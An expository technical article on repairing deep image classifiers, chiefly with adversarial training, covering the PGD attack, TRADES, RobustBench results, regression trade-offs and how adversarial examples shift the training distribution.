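# Adversarial training as a repair for deep neural networks, and what it does to the training data

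## What it means to repair a neural network

Repairing a neural network means changing it after training so that it stops making a known kind of error and keeps what it already does well. Engineers repair networks that steer cars, help diagnose disease or sort photographs when testing or use reveals a failure too serious to leave alone. One method is adversarial training, in which the engineer computes inputs that make the network fail and trains it further on them. The main alternative is to collect ordinary images of the kind the network gets wrong and train it on those. Both methods change the training data, and both can change the network's answers on images the repair was not meant to affect.

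### What a test score leaves out

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each label it knows. The label with the highest probability is its answer. In between sit layers of small computing units, the neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a strength, its weight. Training is a search for good weights. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, the search goes through $n$ labelled examples and looks for the weights $w$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

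$$\text{average loss}(w) = \frac{L(f_w(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(f_w(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first image and $y_1$ is its correct label, and so on up to the last pair. The network with weights $w$ is $f_w$, and the loss $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm, lowers the average penalty by adjusting the weights in small steps.

The examples come from some process, say cars with cameras driving around a city. The training distribution is the probability distribution of images and labels that this process produces. If nine in ten drives happen on dry days, about nine tenths of the terms in the average loss come from dry days, and the network can reach a low average loss while doing badly in the rain.

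Developers check the result on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that developers often create it by splitting one dataset at random. The share of unaltered test images that the network gets right is its clean accuracy. Since a random split draws both parts from the same distribution, clean accuracy is a fair estimate of how the network will do on more images from that distribution, but weak evidence of how it will do on rare cases. If one test image in 500 shows a car half hidden behind a wall, misreading all of these images lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the dataset contains no such images, clean accuracy doesn't reflect the flaw at all.

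Pei and colleagues found that a network on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform correctly turned left for one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. They also cite the Tesla that hit a white trailer against a bright sky, a case that was not in the company's test set. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, generally attribute such failures to a gap between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the network receives in operation. More data narrows the gap but won't close it, because labels cost money and no collection covers every variation.

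### The two demands on a repair

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines repair as taking a network and a set of inputs it gets wrong, and producing a new network that gets them right. This can be done by adjusting the data for retraining or by correcting layers or neurons directly. Yu and colleagues add that the repair must not harm the network's performance on normal data.

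A repair should fix a network's errors without introducing new ones. Meeting only one of these demands is trivial, since a network that answers "car" to everything misses no cars and an unchanged network breaks nothing. You et al. therefore measure both. Their repair rate counts inputs that the network got wrong before the repair and gets right afterward. Their negative flip rate is the share of test inputs that it got right before and gets wrong afterward, which software engineers call regressions. Overall accuracy combines the two, so a repair that fixes 50 images and breaks 40 appears as a gain of ten, even though users may have relied on the 40 it broke.

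A case at Fujitsu shows how strongly the two demands conflict. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried 66 settings of a repair tool, with ten runs each, on a network that sorts car images into seven classes. The dataset had 10,186 images. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions, in which the repaired network misclassifies an image it used to get right. For front and rear views, they avoided both problems, but accuracy rose only slightly. Giving more weight to avoiding regressions reduced them, but it also reduced the number of repairs. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test data, the number of repaired images dropped to about zero or one.

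The wider comparison by You and colleagues supports this. They ran 16 repair methods on five image datasets, and no method gave the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and the old network's correct answers.

### Three kinds of failure

An attacker can cause a failure by altering the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. For each photograph $x$ they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choice:

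$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the $m$ pixel values within their legal range. An exact solution is hard to find, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

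Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, with changes computed to make a particular network misclassify them. How the change is chosen matters more than its size. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half the images right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it misclassified every image when the changes were computed, even though these were less than a tenth as large.

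A second kind of failure can happen without an attacker, when the network receives an input of a kind that was rare in training. Nobody tampered with the images of the white trailer or Fujitsu's half-hidden cars, but the training data contained too few images like them.

Natural corruptions, such as fog, rain or blur, degrade the image of a scene that may itself be common. Yu and colleagues test repairs against fifteen such corruptions. Researchers mostly simulate the weather, and the simulation can be crude, so a network that passes the test may still fail in real weather. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) added artificial fog, rain and blur to driving scenes and found thousands of errors in three of the top networks from a self-driving competition. *DeepRoad* (2018) objected that the effects looked unrealistic because the rain was a group of lines laid over the photograph.

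These distinctions matter because a fix for one kind of failure may not repair another. Yang and colleagues tested this on four datasets and nine networks. They generated failing images in two ways: by following the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss, and with DeepHunter, a testing tool that alters images, including by rotating or blurring them, to activate more neurons. Retraining on the gradient-based images did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the gradient-based failures. Gradient-based retraining still didn't repair DeepHunter's failures when they restricted the tool to pixel changes, so rotation and blur don't fully explain the result. Kinds of failure evidently need to be distinguished more finely than the three described here.

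### Families of repair

Retraining on added data is the most familiar repair. The engineer adds failing inputs, or inputs that resemble them, to the training set and continues training, which can change every weight. Failures are usually few, however, and Yu and colleagues warn that a network retrained on a handful of them may learn those and still fail on similar inputs. Their remedy copies the visual style of the failing images onto ordinary training images, which turns a few examples of a blur into many. Other methods first group the failures by plausible root cause and add images for each group. *PRUNE* (2025) lists other practical drawbacks: the outcome varies from run to run, retraining can be expensive, and the original training data may be private or held by someone else. Even so, in the comparison by You and colleagues, methods that retrain or otherwise adjust the whole network did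 best. They raised accuracy by 0.17% on average, in relative terms, while methods that alter single layers lowered it by 0.50% and methods that alter chosen neurons lowered it by 1.01%.

A more targeted approach edits weights directly, as the Fujitsu tool does. For each weight in a chosen layer, the tool measures how strongly the loss depends on the weight and how much signal the weight passes forward, separately for images the network gets wrong and images it gets right. It selects the weights that rank high on both measures for the failures, except those that also rank high on both for the successes. It then searches for new values for the selected weights, using a score that rewards repaired images and penalises broken ones. *RepTran* (2026) extends this kind of search to transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models. Editing weights this way assumes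 that failures can be traced to particular weights. Vares and Johnson (2025) doubt this in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, arguing that a wrong prediction comes from the network's structure, the input and the interactions among neurons together, rather than from a single faulty part.

Some repair methods prove that the repaired network is correct on certain inputs. *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few images on which an attack succeeded. For each original image, it defines a region containing every image that differs from the original by at most $r$ in any pixel, then adds a small network, called a patch, to handle inputs from that region. A verification tool computes an upper bound on how much each wrong label could outscore the right one anywhere in the region, and training lowers that bound. Once the bound is below zero for every wrong label, the region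 contains no adversarial examples, which testing alone could not establish. The proof covers only these regions, and the method uses a heuristic to choose a patch for all other inputs. PRoViT offers a narrower guarantee. According to *RepTran*, it modifies the last layer of an image transformer and guarantees correct answers on a specified list of images.

### How failing inputs became training data

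Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also trained on them. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set of a small digit classifier. They likened this to hard-negative mining, an established computer vision practice of giving more emphasis to training examples that the model gets wrong. The classifier's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% using dropout, both common safeguards against overfitting. They saw this improvement only when they also perturbed the signals inside the network, layer by layer.

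In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a much faster way to compute adversarial examples, which made it practical to recompute them throughout training as the network changed. Their digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noted that these examples are unusual training data because they are unlikely to occur naturally, whereas ordinary augmentation shifts or flips images in ways that the test set probably contains.

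Software engineers framed repair differently, modeling it on ordinary software testing. A tester finds an input that crashes the program, a programmer fixes the fault, and the input stays in the test suite. Tian and colleagues applied this cycle to driving networks by finding inputs that cause errors and adding them to the training data. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. They reported that retraining on those inputs gave up to 3% better accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. By 2022, Yang and colleagues treated "adversarial example" and "failed test case" as synonyms and called retraining on such inputs adversarial repair.

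The analogy with software repair is useful, but a programmer who patches a line of code can usually say which behaviour the patch affects. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a failing test may pass afterwards without anyone knowing why it failed or what else has changed.

### Where adversarial training belongs

Adversarial training is an unusual form of retraining because the added data depends on the network and changes with it. Researchers disagree on whether it counts as repair. Chi and colleagues list it among the traditional repair methods but object that it proves nothing about the result. Vares and Johnson also list it as a repair method. A study by You and colleagues separates new training algorithms from model fixing and doesn't include adversarial training among its 16 methods, so its retraining results don't establish how well adversarial training would perform.

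The disagreement is partly about when adversarial training is applied. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to build a network that would resist attack, and there was no earlier version whose users could lose anything. The natural comparison was with a network trained the ordinary way. A repairer starts with a network already in use and a particular failure to remove, and may have only part of the original data. Each image that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong counts as damage, even if average accuracy stays the same. Results from training a robust network from scratch are therefore relevant to repair but don't automatically apply to it.

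Repairing a network by retraining requires extra examples, which engineers can either compute using the network itself or collect from the world. They can compute as many as they want and reuse the original labels, since a barely altered image of a panda still shows a panda. But computed examples stay close to images the engineers already have, and nothing like them may ever occur in the world. Collected images show what the network will process in use, but somebody has to find and label them, and the kinds most needed are often rare.

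## How adversarial training is run as a repair

In adversarial training, an attack program searches for a small change to each image in a batch that raises the network's loss. A training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. This cycle repeats for thousands of steps.

To repair a network with adversarial training, an engineer needs the failing network, the images it misclassified, their correct labels, and as much of the original training data as possible. The engineer should also save the old network's answers on a test set before changing anything, because regressions can't be counted without them.

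### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images themselves. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that an attack could cause near each image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, state this as a minimum over a maximum. With $w$ again standing for the weights, it reads:

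$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on this size, $\epsilon$, is the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

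Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name comes from minimisation problems, but in this case the steps go uphill, toward a higher loss. One round of training runs as follows:

1. For each image in the batch, draw a random starting change $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. Keep only the sign, and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
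3. If a pixel value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, pull it back to $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Ten is a common choice.
5. Adjust the weights with one step of gradient descent on the altered images, using the original labels. Then take the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x+\delta^{t}), y))\big)$$

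where $\Pi$ is the projection. The attack ignores the size of each gradient entry because the budget applies to every pixel value separately. A pixel that matters little can still use its whole allowance without taking anything from the others.

In step 5 the program treats the altered images as fixed, although the alterations depend on the network's weights. Dong and colleagues justify this by citing Danskin's theorem. Under certain smoothness conditions, the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at the worst-case image. The justification is only approximate because PGD finds only an approximate worst case.

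### One step by hand

A classifier with two input features and weights (2, −1) computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and answers +1 when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2) has the label +1 and gets a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The margin is the label times the score, which is also 0.8. A positive margin means the answer is correct. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, is 0.371.

The attack can change each feature by at most 0.1. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.1. The worst input is therefore (0.4, 0.3), with a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474.

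PGD reaches the same point in several steps. Suppose the random starting change is (0.03, −0.06) and the step size is 0.04. After three steps the change is (−0.09, 0.06). A fourth step would bring it to (−0.13, 0.10), and the projection pulls the first entry back to −0.10. A single jump of 0.1 in each entry from the original input would have given the same result, because a linear classifier has the same gradient direction everywhere. In a deep network the direction changes along the way, so more steps can find an input with a higher loss.

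Now the weights. For the logistic loss, gradient descent adds to them the learning rate times $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$ times the label times the input. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, the calculation is

$$(2, -1) + 0.378 \times (0.4, 0.3) = (2.151, -0.887)$$

The signs of the weights have not changed, so the worst input is still (0.4, 0.3). Its margin is now 2.151 × 0.4 − 0.887 × 0.3 = 0.594, up from 0.5, and its loss is 0.439.

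An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have produced the weights (2.155, −0.938) and a worst-case margin of 0.581. The adversarial step does better partly because the loss is steeper at the worst input, which makes the step bigger, and partly because it shrinks the second weight more. This attack always reduces the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is 3.04 after the adversarial step and 3.09 after the ordinary one.

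### Norm and budget

A norm measures the size of a change. The formula above uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, so under a fixed limit, changing one pixel a lot leaves less room to change the others. In the hand example, an attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1 would lower the margin by only 0.224, to 0.576, because it could not move both features by the full 0.1.

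The standard budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attack. It ranks them by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The attack is AutoAttack, which runs four attack methods against each trained network. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which means an attack can change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ordinarily trained network gets 94.78% of the unaltered test images right and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

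CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ track with a budget of 0.5, and each budget allows changes that the other doesn't. Changing all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, well over 0.5. But an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attack change one value by half its range, which is far more than 8/255.

The attack should make only changes that could happen to a real input. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, studied a network that labels Android apps as harmful or harmless from a list of features. Each feature is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small amount. The researchers let the attack add at most 20 features, and only ones that it could write into the app's manifest file without breaking the app.

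A repairer who has both the original and the altered version of each failing input can measure the distance between them. If the perturbation budget is smaller than that distance, training does not cover the failure. A budget far above it lowers clean accuracy and may let the attack change what the picture shows, which makes the old label wrong. If the failing images are natural, such as Fujitsu's half-hidden cars, there is no original to measure from, and a budget in pixel values has little to do with the failure.

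The perturbation budget can differ between images. Researchers disagree about how to treat images that the network only barely classifies correctly. Some methods give them more weight in training, and others attack them less. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard network. For images that the network misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, reducing the perturbation, even to nothing, hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. The same reduction on the remaining images clearly damaged robustness.

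In that experiment, Wang and colleagues left images unaltered in training when the network got them wrong. A repairer could do the same with the failing images, attacking them only once the network gets them right. This seems sensible, since there is no correct answer to defend until then, but they tested it on a network they were building rather than repairing.

### One attack step or many

The fast gradient sign method, an attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, so it needs one gradient calculation per image instead of about ten. But a network trained this way may learn to resist only one-step attacks. Its loss surface can bend so that the gradient at the original image points in a harmless direction even though nearby images still fool the network, which researchers call gradient masking. Dong and colleagues note that networks trained on one-step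 examples without a random start or early stopping fail against multi-step attacks.

One-step training works better with a random start. The RobustBench entry from *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong et al., 2020) was trained this way and has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy at 8/255. Multi-step entries from about the same time reach 53% robust accuracy, but they use larger networks, so the number of steps accounts for only part of the difference. One-step training is reasonable for trying out settings, but there is a strong case for using several steps in the final run. A repairer who uses one step for the final run should still test the result with many steps.

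Adding steps to PGD has limited benefit because PGD settles at a local maximum, and runs from different random starts tend to end up near each other. Dong and colleagues therefore train on a distribution of changes around each image. On 100 test images, changes drawn from this distribution were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD. The basic version of their method multiplies PGD's computation by the number of samples drawn at each step. They also developed a version that needs less computation, which trains a second network to produce the changes.

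### Fine-tuning or training afresh

Fine-tuning continues training from the failing network's weights, usually with small steps. It takes less compute than training from scratch and risks fewer regressions, because the new network stays close to the old one. A network retrained from different random weights can match the old one's accuracy but misclassify images that the old one got right.

The argument for training from scratch is that an ordinary network is a poor starting point. Its robust accuracy is zero, so its weights may have to change too much for the repaired network to stay close to the original. Training from random weights, with adversarial examples from the start, leaves no earlier training to undo. But it requires the full training set, which a repairer may not have.

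The evidence on this choice is indirect. RobustBench includes a network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks et al., 2019) that started from pretrained weights and reached 87.11% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy, slightly better than a deeper network from the same year without pretraining. But the pretraining was itself adversarial, so the starting weights already had some robustness, which a failing network's weights usually lack.

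For most repairs, I expect fine-tuning to be the better first attempt, with training from scratch as the fallback. In either case, the engineer should hold out some images, attack them after each pass through the training data, and keep the weights that classify the attacked images most accurately, because robust accuracy on new images can start to fall while it is still rising on the training images.

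### A fixed batch or fresh examples

The older method of retraining computes the adversarial images once, adds them to the training set and continues training. It takes little compute, and an engineer can inspect all the added images. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) showed how misleading its results can be in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They added 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 originals in CIFAR-10 and retrained the network. The retrained network scored about 90% on altered test images made before the retraining, almost as high as its 92% on clean images.

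The attacks were then rerun on the retrained network. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's output, fooled it on 99% of images, the same as before retraining. So did the Carlini-Wagner attack, which solves a similar minimisation problem. The network had learned the earlier adversarial images, but the attacks used its new gradients to make others.

These two attacks have no fixed budget, so they nearly always succeed, and the 99% success rate doesn't show whether they had to alter the images more than before. The one-step attack is easier to interpret because its budget stayed the same. Its success rate fell from 93% to 48% when Thakur and colleagues added only 9,000 altered images, and adding more of the same kind lowered it slightly further, to 45%.

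The number of altered images mattered more against a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Its success rate fell from 82% to 26% with 9,000 altered images and to 13% with 50,000. Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is a good defence when the attacker cannot see the network's gradients. This is optimistic because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, an attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and use the substitute's gradients.

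A repairer who has altered images but no labels for them can copy labels from similar original images. When Thakur and colleagues did this for the universal perturbation, giving each altered image the label of the most similar original, about 98% of the labels were right.

The malware study suggests that adding more altered examples can make a network easier to fool. Grosse and colleagues took networks that already detected malware and trained each for one more pass on 20, 100 or 250 altered malicious apps, mixed with harmless apps. In one network, whose original training batches were 30% malware, 100 altered apps reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to as much as 79%. A network whose original batches were half malware improved only with 250 altered apps, and the attack's success rate fell just one point, from 69% to 68%.

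These effects are small, and a change of six points could be chance. An earlier table in the same paper gives a success rate of 63% for a network with the same design and malware ratio as the 30% network, ten points below the 73% baseline used here. Grosse and colleagues also made the altered apps only once. They recommended repeating the cycle against each new network, or computing adversarial examples continuously, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done.

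Image research has since switched to computing adversarial examples continuously during training, with much better results. RobustBench attacks every network after training, with full access to its gradients, which is the test that Thakur's networks failed. The listed CIFAR-10 networks still classify between 41% and 74% of images correctly under this attack. A fixed batch is still useful as a regression test to confirm that the repaired network handles the inputs that prompted the repair.

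### Clean images and the TRADES loss

The min-max objective trains on attacked images only. Many engineers mix in the clean ones, with a share $\rho$ for the attacked images:

$$(1-\rho)\,L(f_w(x),y) + \rho\,L(f_w(x+\delta),y)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and attacked images equally, which in the hand example gives a loss of 0.423, halfway between 0.371 and 0.474. More clean images help the network keep its old answers, and more attacked images make it harder to fool.

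A repairer also has to decide how often to show the network the failing images. If there are 200 of them in a training set of 50,000, they make up only 0.4% of the weight in the loss, and training may barely correct the failures. Showing each one ten times as often raises this to about 4%. Showing them much more often than that risks the network memorising them.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, replaced the mixture with a loss called TRADES. They split the errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong even without an attack, and others are right until the attack pushes them across the boundary between two labels. TRADES has a term for each:

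$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(f_w(x_i),y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an attack. The engineer sets the relative weight of the two terms with $\beta$.

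In the hand example, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.690 on the original input and 0.622 on the worst one. The divergence is 0.010. With $\beta$ at 1 the total loss is 0.381, and with $\beta$ at 6 it is 0.431.

The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images. This is a drawback for a repair, because if the network gets a clean image wrong, the second term pushes it to give nearby images the same wrong answer. Only the first term corrects the failing images, and with a large $\beta$ the second term can outweigh it. The TRADES network on RobustBench has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy.

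### Extra images from a generative model

A network needs more data to correctly classify every input within the perturbation budget of each image than to classify only the images themselves. For a simple model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the lower bounds on ordinary and robust error grows with the number of input dimensions, and that extra unlabelled points can close this gap.

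Generative models can supply such images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set, and can then produce as many as the engineer wants. On RobustBench, a large network by Gowal and colleagues (2020) had 57.14% robust accuracy without extra images and 65.87% with additional real ones. In 2021 the same design reached 66.10% with generated images. Clean accuracy was 85.29% without extra images, 88.74% with generated ones and 91.10% with real ones. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

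Better generators raised the scores further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy with the same network design. A copy of the leaderboard text in *Initial Query* lists 50 million synthetic images for this result, or 1,000 for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set.

A generator is unlikely to fill the gap in the training data that caused a natural failure. If it learned from a training set with hardly any half-hidden cars, it will produce hardly any. Generated images add training examples similar to those already in the data.

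### Accuracy and cost in late 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench table has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, which is 94 layers deep and 16 times the basic width, and it has roughly 366 million weights, calculated from that layout. A system that combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one has the highest clean accuracy among the robust entries, 95.23%, but its robust accuracy is 68.06%.

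In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, the best listed result at a budget of 4/255 is 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The network is a Swin-L, a transformer with roughly 200 million weights, combined with MeanSparse, a filter applied to its internal signals after training.

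The robust accuracy given for the ImageNet network may be too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same add-on, Bunzel gives 75.28% while Croce and colleagues give 73.10%, probably because Bunzel reports the AutoAttack score and Croce and colleagues look for the lowest score that any known attack has achieved. If a stronger attack also exists for the ImageNet network, its real score is lower.

Bigger networks and more data should still help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which CIFAR-10 robustness grows with both but levels off near 90%, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images. That limit is an extrapolation, since no listed network is close to it.

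Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Training with ten attack steps per weight update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training on the same number of images, and training with one attack step takes about twice as much. Fine-tuning can offset this. A repair with ten attack steps and a tenth as many weight updates as the original training takes about 1.1 times as much computation as the original. The record-setting networks take much more, because they are very large and are trained with the attack for a long time on generated images.

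### Attacks that the training left out

Yang and colleagues warn that a retrained network mainly resists the attack that supplied its training images. Training on fresh multi-step examples has weakened this objection but not removed it for attacks with the same norm and budget. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, one listed network classified 58% of 50 test images correctly under plain PGD and 52% after two stronger attacks.

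Protection can also carry over to another norm. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ changes and also tested them against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes. It replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions, and adjusted the training scheme. Robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack rose, and robustness to the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks rose even more. This can help a repairer who is unsure of the exact form of the attack, but robustness at the budgets in the other norms must still be tested separately.

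Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes that are not small in any of these norms. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They report that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But an engineer whose network fails in fog could run this repair correctly, see robust accuracy rise from zero to above 50%, and still end up with a network that does worse in fog than the original.

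## How adversarial training changes the training distribution

Ordinary training draws every batch from one fixed distribution of images and labels, but adversarial training recomputes its altered images using the network's current weights, so the distribution the network learns from keeps changing throughout training.

### The induced distribution

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, give this moving distribution a formal definition. Let $D$ be the original training distribution and $(X, Y)$ an image and label drawn from it. At step $t$ the network has weights $w_t$. Write $A_t(X, Y)$ for the altered image that the PGD attack produces from $X$ against those weights. The induced distribution $\tilde{D}_t$ is the distribution of the pair

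$$\big(A_t(X, Y),\; Y\big)$$

With a learning rate $\eta$, the next weights are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{w}(A_t(x_i, y_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w = w_t}$$

where the altered images stay fixed while the program computes the gradient. This is one step of ordinary gradient descent on a sample from $\tilde{D}_t$. The next step uses $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$, which is a different distribution.

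The definition uses the label $Y$ twice. The attack alters the image to push the network's answer away from $Y$, so the alteration can carry information about the label. The altered image also keeps the label $Y$, however the alteration changed the picture.

In the worked example, the linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and the attack has a budget of 0.1, so the attack moves every input labelled +1 by (−0.1, +0.1) and every input labelled −1 by (+0.1, −0.1). The induced distribution is the original one with each class shifted a fixed distance toward the wrong side of the boundary. For a given budget, the shift depends only on the signs of the weights, so it changes only when a weight changes sign. If the second weight became positive, inputs labelled +1 would move by (−0.1, −0.1) instead. In a deep network, the direction also depends on the image, and a small change in the weights can change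 it.

### How far a small change moves the distribution

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRADES applies to a network's output probabilities, can also compare two distributions of images. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is the average, over images drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each image is under $P$ than under $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

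The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is hard to compute for real photographs because nobody can write down their distribution, but an idealised case gives a rough idea of its size.

Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of the others, and the attack shifts every value by 8/255. For one value the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

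$$\frac{(8/255)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.0079 \text{ nats}$$

Divergences add up across independent values, so the whole image gives 3,072 × 0.0079, or about 24 nats. No pixel changes enough for a person to notice. An ideal observer who knew both distributions would guess the source correctly 52.5% of the time from one colour value, but would be wrong only about once in 4,000 images after seeing the whole image.

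The figure of 24 nats depends heavily on the assumptions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the divergence depends on the pattern of the change. In the extreme case where all the values in an image are always equal, brightening it by 8/255 gives only 0.008 nats. In the same case, a pattern that raises some values and lowers others produces images that never occur in the original distribution, so the divergence is infinite.

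The calculation also assumes that the attack shifts every image in the same way, which is true within each class for a linear classifier. If each value instead moved up or down at random, independently in every image, the divergence would drop to about 0.19 nats, because the shifts would mostly look like a little extra noise. Attacks on deep networks fit neither case. They tailor the change to each image, but the universal perturbation that Thakur and colleagues tested fooled a network on most images, which suggests that some of the directions that work are shared across images. The figure of 24 nats illustrates how small changes add up and is not an estimate for CIFAR-10.

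### Mixing added images with the originals

Most repairs keep the original images and add others. If added images from a distribution $Q$ make up a share $a$ of the training data, the network learns from the mixture

$$M = (1-a)\,P + a\,Q$$

Every original image keeps at least $1-a$ of its former probability, so the divergence from the original data to the mixture has a limit:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) \le -\log(1-a)$$

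The limit is 0.105 nats when added images make up a tenth of the training set, and 0.69 nats when they make up half. The argument doesn't depend on what the added images are, so the limit is the same for photographs of half-hidden cars and for adversarial examples. If the training set contains only attacked images, $a = 1$ and there is no limit.

The divergence in the other direction, from the mixture to the original data, does depend on the added images. Suppose one in 500 of the original images shows a half-hidden car, and a repairer adds more until the added images make up a tenth of the data. Half-hidden cars are then about 51 times as common as before, and $\text{KL}(M\,\|\,P)$ is 0.31 nats. If the added tenth comes from the shifted bell curves instead, the divergence is about 2.1 nats. Moving the added images further from the original data increases the divergence without limit, because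 the mixture then puts a tenth of its weight where the original distribution has almost none.

Adding natural images can also make this divergence infinite, for example if they show half-hidden cars and the original data contains none. The practical difference is that such cars will appear when the network is in use.

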